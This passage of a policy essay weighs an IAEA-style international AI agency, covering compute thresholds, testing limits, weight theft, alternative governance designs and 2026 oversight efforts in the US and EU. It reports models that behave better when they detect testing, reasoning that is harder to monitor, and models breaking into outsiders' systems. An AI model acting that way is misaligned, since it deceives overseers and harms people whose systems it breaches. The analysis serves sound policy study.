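|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 47 MW |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 | 16 MW |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

After a little more than a year, a developer could reproduce the model without reaching the American thresholds. After about two and a half years, the data center needed to do so would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably, and better chips would shrink it further. After a little more than three years, a developer could reproduce the model without reaching the European threshold.

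Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites roughly two to six times a year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^25 in a little over three years if the compute needed halved every year, but in about seven months if it fell 60-fold every year. Treaties take years to amend, so an agency could hardly set a threshold in one without knowing which rate is closer to the truth.

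Small developers may benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If that pattern holds, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would fall further behind the table's schedule than a large company would. A cap on the largest training runs might also slow the gains.

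Meanwhile, the training compute of the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the safety report, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models. Some researchers have already proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 for this reason. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. An agency would raise it as the frontier moved if it wanted to watch only the frontier, as Altman prefers, but would have to lower it every year to keep a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, away from unsupervised developers.

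Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep lowering it indefinitely. They would have inspectors monitor the most advanced models so that governments learn about a dangerous ability early and can prepare defenses before it becomes cheap. This is more achievable, but many people would expect much more from an agency meant to prevent catastrophes, and the approach works only if a defense exists.

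### Compute that a training threshold leaves out

A developer can spread one training run over many sites. If the company in the example used 100 sites, each would hold 1,000 chips and draw 1.4 MW. The total compute would still exceed the legal thresholds, but inspectors would have no single large building to look for. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, so distributed training is more of a future problem for inspectors than a present one. Chip registers and reports from staff would still help, since a distributed run would need as many chips as a run at one site and probably at least as many people.

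The compute that a model uses after training is a bigger gap. A model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but only 10^24 in one that uses more compute for each answer. The second model would fall below every threshold discussed here. The paper surveyed existing compute thresholds and found none that places a duty on compute used after training.

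Regulators can't identify dangerous models just by measuring the computing used to run them, because a popular chatbot that helps with homework may use far more in a day than a few copies of a dangerous model running in a basement. Training needs thousands of chips working together, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, according to Barnett. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to worry about small clusters everywhere, and no company could prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore argues that governments should prevent the training of such models rather than try to contain them afterward.

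AI research done by AI inside a company may be the hardest case for inspectors. Much of it consists of running finished models that write code, plan experiments and analyze results, which a current sensor would not distinguish from answering customers. The experiments could be many small training runs, each below the threshold. Recursive self-improvement could therefore begin without any training run exceeding the threshold, and it would also speed up the efficiency gains that make the threshold less effective.

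*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what inspectors would need to detect forbidden research on chips they already monitor. They would examine training runs for new methods, review the training data, and use software to scan what people ask the models, which tools the models use and what the models produce. This would give the agency access to every AI company's most valuable secrets and, if it also scanned customers' use, to a huge number of private conversations. Automated scanning that reports only suspicious cases would reduce the intrusion. But research that makes a model safer often uses the same methods as research that makes it more capable, so a program, or even an expert, would have trouble telling the two apart.

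A company's internal use of AI is thus hard to measure remotely. Inspectors would learn more by asking the company how much of its research is done by AI, how fast the AI is improving its models, and who can stop it, then checking the answers against internal records and interviews with staff.

### What a model test can establish

Inspectors can learn little about a model from a count of compute, so they would also have to test models directly. Tests are good at proving that a model can do something. If a model gives an evaluator working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, or breaks into a computer during an exercise, the developer can't reasonably deny that it has that ability. A failed test can also change what a company does, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

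A model's failure at a dangerous task is much weaker evidence than its success, because the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask. They have perhaps a few weeks, while users will have months and will invent tools that did not exist during the test. A fair test of ability also requires a version of the model without its safeguards, because someone may later remove them. If evaluators can use only the public product, they are mostly testing how well it refuses.

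Tests of behavior have a statistical limit as well. A model that behaves acceptably in all of 10,000 trials could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, misbehave in up to three of every 10,000 cases. At 100 million requests a day, that would allow up to 30,000 failures a day. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is unlikely for the rare situations where a catastrophe might start.

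A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and more trials of the same kind would not correct for this. Evaluators can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Finding nothing suspicious in that reasoning would therefore give an inspector only limited reassurance.

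Inspectors must also make sure they are testing the right model. A company may have several versions, including some that only its own staff use, and any change made after a test could alter the result. A digital fingerprint can confirm that two files are identical, but inspectors still need to know which file is running on the company's machines. Companies worry that testers could leak or steal a model. Some chips can run an agreed test on an encrypted model and release only the result. The UK institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues caution that current versions of the technology probably have exploitable weaknesses.

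Audits cover things that tests can't. Auditors can read records, question staff and examine security to find out whether a company ran the evaluations it described, reported its incidents and protected its models from theft, and whether managers overruled a warning. But neither audits nor tests can make up for badly chosen rules. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might verify that a model scored below a limit on a test and still not know whether the limit was set at the right level.

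A sensible agency would therefore act if a model failed a test, and let the company continue only for a while if it passed. It would also have to test models during training, because companies can use them internally long before release. If it tested the model in the example when training reached 10^25 FLOP and again each time the total doubled, the tests would fall on about days 3, 6, 12, 23, 46 and 93. The last two tests would be more than six weeks apart, and a company whose AI does much of its research might not want to pause for the inspectors even then.

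## Is a nuclear-style agency the right model for AI?

The IAEA's approach suits the machines that train AI much better than the finished AI models. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centers roughly as the IAEA counts nuclear fuel and visits reactors. But anyone who holds a finished model can copy it, and no instrument can measure how dangerous it is. An AI agency based on the IAEA would therefore have to do much of its work before a model exists, and it would need powers over safety that the IAEA has never had.

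Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how different the two technologies are. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it breaks down, because it is worth knowing that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI. The case for an agency rests on five premises:

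1. The danger from frontier AI crosses borders, so national rules can't contain it.
2. Building dangerous AI takes a scarce input that inspectors can count.
3. Inspectors can tell dangerous uses from harmless ones.
4. States will accept inspection in return for benefits.
5. Governments can build the agency in time.

An agency as strong as the one OpenAI described in 2023 needs all five. A more modest one could do without some of them.

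### Does the danger cross borders?

In June 2023, Stewart objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do. He argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and what it is. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarizes his advice as identifying the specific paths to catastrophe before designing controls. Later that month, Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They worried that talk of extinction was distracting governments from harm that AI was already doing.

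The evidence has changed since then. In 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems, which such models could also do across borders. The premise requires only a danger serious enough that countries want a say in each other's rules. A major cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would qualify, though the break-ins are still far from showing a path to extinction. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies to critics like Stewart that governments can settle much of the dispute by testing how much each new model helps an attacker. This is a good answer for weapons and hacking but a weaker one for loss of control, since a model may behave well only because it is being tested.

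Agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons also achieved less than this objection implies. No government doubted the bomb's power after Hiroshima, but the Baruch Plan still failed. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Stewart is probably right that states need a shared view of the threat, but they also have to believe that limiting a rival is worth accepting limits themselves.

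International inspectors become necessary when someone could gain from breaking the rules in secret. Unsafe airliners also endanger people across borders, but governments manage that risk through shared standards and national regulators, since no country gains from unsafe planes. In AI, a company or country that secretly pulled ahead might gain enormously.

### Is there something to count?

The comparison works best for AI chips. Ansari notes that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, come in measurable amounts and pass through a few suppliers. Belfield finds the chip supply chain even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But hidden chips are harder to find. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear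 materials, unlike chips, leave unique traces that routine inspections can detect.

The accounting stops working once a model is trained. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inspectors' count would not change. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through chips, concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

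Some developers also publish their models' weights deliberately. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that little can then stop a model from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" to such a release in the world of nuclear weapons.

Belfield proposes monitoring the training run, as the IAEA monitors enrichment, rather than trying to track the finished model. An agency could also make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave a training center. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model over the network would take about 93 days, although an employee with a portable drive might need only a few hours. A thief would also need chips to run the model. A criminal gang might run a few copies, but not the huge number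 that a large company could use for AI research.

These measures would help a lot against theft, but they wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately publishing its weights. To prevent that, the agency would need the power to forbid developers to release the weights of models above its threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, and outside researchers learn a great deal from models they can take apart. The agency would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of a mistaken release, which can't be undone.

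An AI agency would also lack a fixed measure of danger. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is a rough convention, but the physics behind it will not change. A threshold in FLOP would become outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. The agency could revise the threshold every year if the treaty let it do so by majority vote, but governments would then be agreeing to a treaty without knowing what its most important number would become.

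### Can inspectors tell dangerous AI from harmless AI?

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear controls work largely because civilian and military programs are so different. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than it is made to sound. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate plutonium for civilian fuel. A plant that enriches natural uranium to 4.5% for a power station has already done about 70% of the work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%. The IAEA has always had to deal with material that could serve either purpose, and it can do so because an instrument can distinguish 4.5% from 90%, whatever the owner says the uranium is for.

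Nobody has such an instrument for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but that an inspector of AI capabilities must be as capable as the system under inspection. That claim is too strong for some tests, since an examiner who could never break into a bank's network can still see that a model has done it. The claim is much closer to the truth when the examiner must decide whether a model is hiding an ability, or whether its plan for a safer successor contains a subtle flaw. Inspectors could get help from other AI, but the best models would come from the companies they were inspecting.

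An agency could set conditions for the model itself, such as good security, working safeguards and passing scores on certain tests, instead of sorting safe uses from dangerous ones. It would then have to recognize only some dangerous models rather than every dangerous use. This would probably be good enough for commercial AI.

Military AI is much harder for the agency to cover, because an army may want the abilities that the tests are meant to catch. Few armies would let inspectors in, but if the agency exempted military models, a government could move its riskiest project into the defense ministry. The nuclear system exempted the weapons of five countries and focused on keeping other countries from getting them. An AI agency that exempted the American and Chinese militaries would leave out two of the organizations best placed to build a dangerous system.

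### What would states get in return?

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons could get access to civilian nuclear technology if they accepted safeguards, and several AI proposals copy this bargain. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as Hatz describes it, countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that don't join. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

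Brazil or Indonesia might well accept the bargain, since neither can make the chips. The United States would gain much less access because its companies design them, yet Altman's agency would most need to inspect the leading countries. Those countries may also give up more than the nuclear powers did. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred warheads, but Klyman and Piliero list advantages that don't plateau as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. The benefit for the leaders would have to be reliable information about one another. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage, as the Soviet Union believed Baruch's would. China could see an agency that rationed American chips in much the same way.

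Stewart also objected that private companies dominate AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. This objection is weaker than it seems, because private companies own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and a government that signs a safeguards agreement must make them cooperate. Klyman and Piliero suggest the Outer Space Treaty as a model, since it similarly makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Belfield thinks an AI agency could concentrate on five to ten large companies. The objection still has some force because a government may understand less than its companies do, or depend on them too heavily to overrule them.

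### Could governments build it in time?

The IAEA was founded almost twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and its Board approved the Additional Protocol forty years after that. Belfield, who supports an AI agency, admits that such institutions may take years or decades to build. If Altman's timeline for superintelligence is right, an agency that developed at the IAEA's pace would come far too late.

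But most of the nuclear delay was political, and inspections have sometimes started much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a class of missiles in December 1987, after years of talks, and began inspecting each other's sites the following July. In 1991, IAEA inspectors were in Iraq about six weeks after the Security Council ordered the country to disarm. The missile treaty needed only two governments, and both wanted it, while Iraq had just lost a war and could hardly refuse. If the few countries with frontier AI developers wanted an agreement, inspections could perhaps start as quickly, using site visits and records until better methods were ready.

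Belfield would start with national institutes that test models. The institutes would agree on methods, governments would turn those methods into standards, and the agency would monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centers. This order is politically sensible because each step requires a little more trust than the last, but it is a poor plan if the danger comes before inspections begin.

A crisis could speed up the creation of an international AI agency. According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered radical plans for atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, and governments would make better use of it if they already had a draft treaty and trained inspectors. But governments that wait for a disaster are assuming it will be small.

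### Other designs

In 2023, Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute argued that the IAEA had already failed even with nuclear energy. Afina and Lewis, who also reject it as a model for AI, call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq. Their assessment looks generous in 2026 because the agency has lost access in Iran. But Watson's is too harsh, since the agency did catch North Korea's false declaration.

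Ansari summarizes a 2023 proposal by Lewis Ho and colleagues for four kinds of international AI institution. A scientific body would assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. A second organization would set standards and monitor compliance, like the IAEA or the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering. An access initiative would spread the benefits of AI, as Gavi does with vaccines, and a joint project modeled on CERN would do safety research. Governments could want all four because each would do a different job.

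Afina and Lewis prefer a scientific panel at the international level. It would address Stewart's complaint that governments do not agree on the threat, and it would be relatively easy to set up because it would not bind anyone. But the IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each major assessment, and a report on AI that took that long would be too outdated to be useful. A panel also could not stop anyone from releasing a model.

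Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each government supervises its airlines. It can't ground a plane, but the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries with inadequate supervision, which gives those countries a strong reason to improve. Under the 2023 proposal, countries could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified places and withhold chips from those places. Belfield contrasts this with an IAEA-style agency, which would monitor individual companies and data centers and might inspect them itself.

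The better choice depends on who is likely to cheat. Certification is enough if companies might deceive their governments, because it makes each government supervise its companies properly and keeps foreign inspectors away from trade secrets. But if a government might help its own company cheat, other countries can't put much trust in its regulator and need inspectors of their own. AI presents both problems, and the race between the United States and China makes the second more serious.

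Certification also requires national regulators with real power, and Anthropic proposed one in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. The evaluators would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks, according to The Decoder. Amodei compared the system to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before they can carry passengers. The government could block or withdraw a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would be tied to the developer's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

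Anthropic later gave Congress a draft bill with more precise triggers. According to 龙, the Commerce Department could halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers would undergo at least two independent assessments a year.

This power to stop a model, which OpenAI's blueprint does not give the government, would be hard to use well. The FAA takes years to certify a new type of airliner, even though engineers understand why planes crash. AI companies release new models every few months, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. These are essentially the four areas Anthropic wants tested.

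Aviation also shows the risk of relying on one regulator. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the FAA did. An AI company's home regulator could be as slow to act, which is a good reason to have other countries check the regulator's work. Anthropic's proposal is aimed mainly at the US government, so it would do little about a dangerous model built in China.

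Klyman and Piliero would rather regulate what countries do with AI than who can build it. They cite a US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limited dangerous maneuvers and required warnings about them without reducing either navy. Countries could similarly warn each other about AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a mix of overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

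| Design | What it checks | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | Developers, data centers and models | States that join and, through them, their companies | Needs deep access and methods that don't exist yet |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Whether national regulators do their job | Governments, through trade and chip restrictions | Depends on each regulator's honesty |
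| Scientific panel (Afina and Lewis) | Evidence about risks | Nobody | Cannot stop a release |
| Access initiative (Ho and colleagues) | Whether recipients meet its conditions | Countries that want help | Has little hold over the leaders |
| Joint safety research (Ho and colleagues) | Which safety methods work | Its participants | Other developers can ignore its findings |
| Aviation-style testing (Anthropic) | Frontier models | Developers under one government's authority | Stops at the border |
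| Rules of conduct (Klyman and Piliero) | What countries do with AI, and their warnings | Governments that sign | Leaves the technology itself unlimited |

Certification with strong national testing looks like the best way to enforce ordinary safety standards, and it is closer to how governments already regulate nuclear safety. An IAEA-style inspectorate is better suited to the narrower task of checking chips and very large training runs, where governments have the most reason to distrust one another. The agency Altman supports, as people have described it, would do both.

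### Merging the laboratories

Altman's two alternatives to the agency would end the race by leaving only one place to build the strongest AI. In Hassabis's original version of the "Demis plan", many countries would have jointly run a single laboratory. CERN is an attractive example because its members share machines that few of them could afford alone, and its physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A merged AI laboratory would have more in common with Baruch's international atomic authority, because it would have to keep its most important results secret, would own enormously valuable products and would attract military interest.

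The great advantage is that a laboratory without rivals could pause for six months to fix a safety problem without being overtaken. OpenAI accepted this reasoning in its 2018 Charter, which 新智元 recalls. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

In November 2023, just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to replace him and to consider merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both offers, according to a Reuters report that 新智元 retells. A merger would be much harder now. By October 2026, Anthropic was reportedly hoping to go public at a $2 trillion valuation, and OpenAI was raising money at more than $1.4 trillion. Huxiu asks who would run the combined laboratory and expects the power struggle to continue inside it.

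Governments would also have to decide which countries could join it. Belfield describes a partnership between the United States and its allies that would start with a pilot project, then absorb the remaining efforts, and finally reach agreements with adversaries. Until then, China would still be racing. The merged laboratory also could not rely on secrecy to keep its lead. Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and expects espionage to keep rival AI teams close behind. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN to work on technical standards and ethics instead of creating a body like CERN.

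### One dominant firm

Yudkowsky did not recommend the option that Altman named after him. His 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, used burning all GPUs only as an illustration. He has since campaigned for an international ban on building superintelligence, which is much closer to Altman's agency than to a corporate monopoly.

Having a clear winner may make the AI race safer. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz's review also covers, found that technology races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. A company with a three-year lead could spend one of those years on safety and still be ahead, but it would have to choose to do so, because nobody could force it.

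The company's own government might also seize control of it before it could win, and foreign governments would have strong reasons to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states deter attempts at AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure, an idea adapted from nuclear deterrence. If that threat is credible, trying to win outright could start a conflict. Gibbons already likens the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, though voters choose the president.

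### How the three compare

| Option | Concentration of power | Agreement required | If someone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Several developers remain; the agency can restrain them | All countries with frontier developers | The others are still near the frontier and can respond, if inspectors notice in time |
| Merged laboratory | One developer under shared control | The same countries, plus companies and their shareholders | A member that leaves can take staff and copied models; an outsider can race ahead during a pause |
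| Single firm | One developer under private control | None between rivals | Rivals may resort to sabotage before it wins; nobody can restrain it afterward |

The agency does best at limiting concentration of power, mainly because it could forbid a model but not build one. A company or country that captured it could still use it to hold back rivals, but those rivals would keep their own researchers and chips and could leave the agency. By contrast, whoever captured a laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world.

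The agency would also require less agreement than the merger, because governments would have to accept inspectors but companies could keep their owners, products and trade secrets. The single firm needs no treaty, so it is the only one of the three that could emerge while negotiations continued.

The agency's weakness is that a developer could cheat. If the agency ordered a pause and one developer secretly kept working for six months, the others would fall six months behind, and they might never catch up if the cheat's AI had started improving itself. Merging the developers into one laboratory would remove that temptation among its members, provided they had truly handed over their chips and staff. An agency would have to detect cheating early enough for the others to react, which requires chip-monitoring methods that are still experimental. If its inspections were slow, an agency would suit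 a world in which AI advances steadily and a few months' lead matters little. If a few months could decide the race, the merged laboratory would be safer in principle, but someone would still have to check for secret projects outside it.

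## How much of such an agency already exists?

By December 2026, several organizations were doing part of the proposed agency's job. The European Commission had the strongest legal powers over catastrophic risk. Since August it had been able to demand access to a frontier model and tell the developer to take it off the European market. American and British government experts tested new models only with the developers' consent, and no international body could make a developer do anything.

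In 2023, OpenAI's leaders expected companies to adopt good practices voluntarily, countries to make them compulsory, and an international authority to follow. Work on all three stages is instead happening at the same time, and none is complete. An agency needs the power to inspect a developer and to refuse it permission to proceed, so those two powers are a good test of each stage's progress.

### What companies do voluntarily

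Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to apply. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The company writes it, tests its models against it and decides whether they pass. It can also change the framework, as it did in 2025 when it allowed itself to match a rival's risky release.

Outsiders currently inspect AI companies by invitation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by American and British government experts with concrete improvements to the company's systems. On October 19, Anthropic promised to propose, by mid-December, how outside evaluators working inside a company could see more of its models and internal information while staying independent. According to Huxiu, it also promised that by January 15, 2027, it would either publish a policy framework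 for the pace of AI research or explain why it had not. Anthropic reasoned that existing rules mostly govern the release of dangerous systems, while automated research could make AI improve faster than safety work can follow. It committed only to making proposals, but few other voluntary efforts address the pace of research.

The companies' most ambitious plan is for a shared standards body. Hassabis proposed one in July 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines their records and punishes violations. Under his proposal, testing would be voluntary at first, and formal requirements for release might follow once the process had matured. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google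 are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies originally wanted the federal government to oversee it, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration.

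This was a serious loss because FINRA's power comes from the government. American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in the business. A developer, however, could leave the Standards Authority and continue selling its models. The founders have not said what enforcement powers the new body would have, and without legal backing, the worst penalty it could impose would probably be bad publicity.

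The founders also disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave the work to independent evaluators, Huxiu reports. A central laboratory could test every model with the same methods, so its results would be comparable, and fewer people would need access to the companies' secrets. But it would be judging the models of the companies that created it and presumably pay for it. Independent evaluators would be less tied to the founders, but they would still need money, compute and access, and if each developer chose its own evaluator, it could choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The authority could reduce this problem by assigning an evaluator to each developer and paying the evaluators from a common fund.

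OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, a project hosted by the nonprofit Linux Foundation, to turn broad standards into specific criteria that outside assessors can check. A future agency could adopt these criteria, but the foundation can't stop a developer that fails to meet them from releasing its model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers several important companies outside the group planning the Standards Authority, but it does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

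The two-page accord describes a chain of checks inside each company, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, looks for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor does too. Both report to an independent board committee, which must see that the company fixes any problems.

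The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have set minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

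The companies have agreed on a deadline for hiring auditors but not for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The hiring deadline is also a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will presumably use. Because those standards are internal, a company could write weak ones and pass an audit just by following them. Wheeler (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

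Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that governments might eventually write its measures into law. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking with self-regulation. An auditor can report a dangerous model to the board, but only the company can decide to withhold it.

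The promises have some legal force. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so federal regulators could act against a developer that falsely advertised a successful audit. The accord also covers a model's training, whereas most laws on AI focus on what companies release. If the auditors are competent and can see everything, a board could learn much more from their reports than from a public test. But the rest of the world may never see those reports, and a foreign government would have little reason to trust them.

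### What the European Union can compel

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require the developer to reduce a risk, according to the European Commission. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

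These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company can be fined just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this is a big change from voluntary testing, because they now have to provide documents when the AI Office asks for them.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, but a company building data centers on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project would spend that much in less than a week. Losing European customers would deter such a company more than the fine.

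Unlike a license, the system lets a developer release a model without the Commission's approval, but the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. A training run on 100,000 H100 chips would cross that threshold on its third day, so if the company planned to offer the model in Europe, the Commission should hear about the run by about day 17. If the run lasted 100 days, officials would have nearly three months to ask questions before it ended, though they would still depend on the company to count its compute honestly.

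The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with companies about how they meet the rules, and to use its formal powers only if these fail. This is reasonable for a new regulator that has a lot to learn, but it also lets a company prolong the talks while its model stays on sale, much as the IAEA's Board spent fifteen months waiting for Iran to cooperate.

The EU AI Office may not have enough people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found its planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit decisions, to as late as December 2027, though Lawfare notes that this does not directly affect the powers over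 general-purpose models.

The Act itself has other limits. It exempts military and national security uses, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can remove a model from the European market but can't stop the developer from selling it in America or using it internally. A company could also leave Europe, as Altman briefly threatened to do in 2023. It would lose many customers, but the Commission would have little power over its later models.

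China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet security requirements and register many of their services with the authorities, who can keep a service off the market. Those requirements deal heavily with political content, so it is hard to infer from them whether China would block a model because it could help design a pathogen.

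### The first European test

The break-ins of summer 2026 gave the AI Office its first big case. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One of the questions was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

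On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

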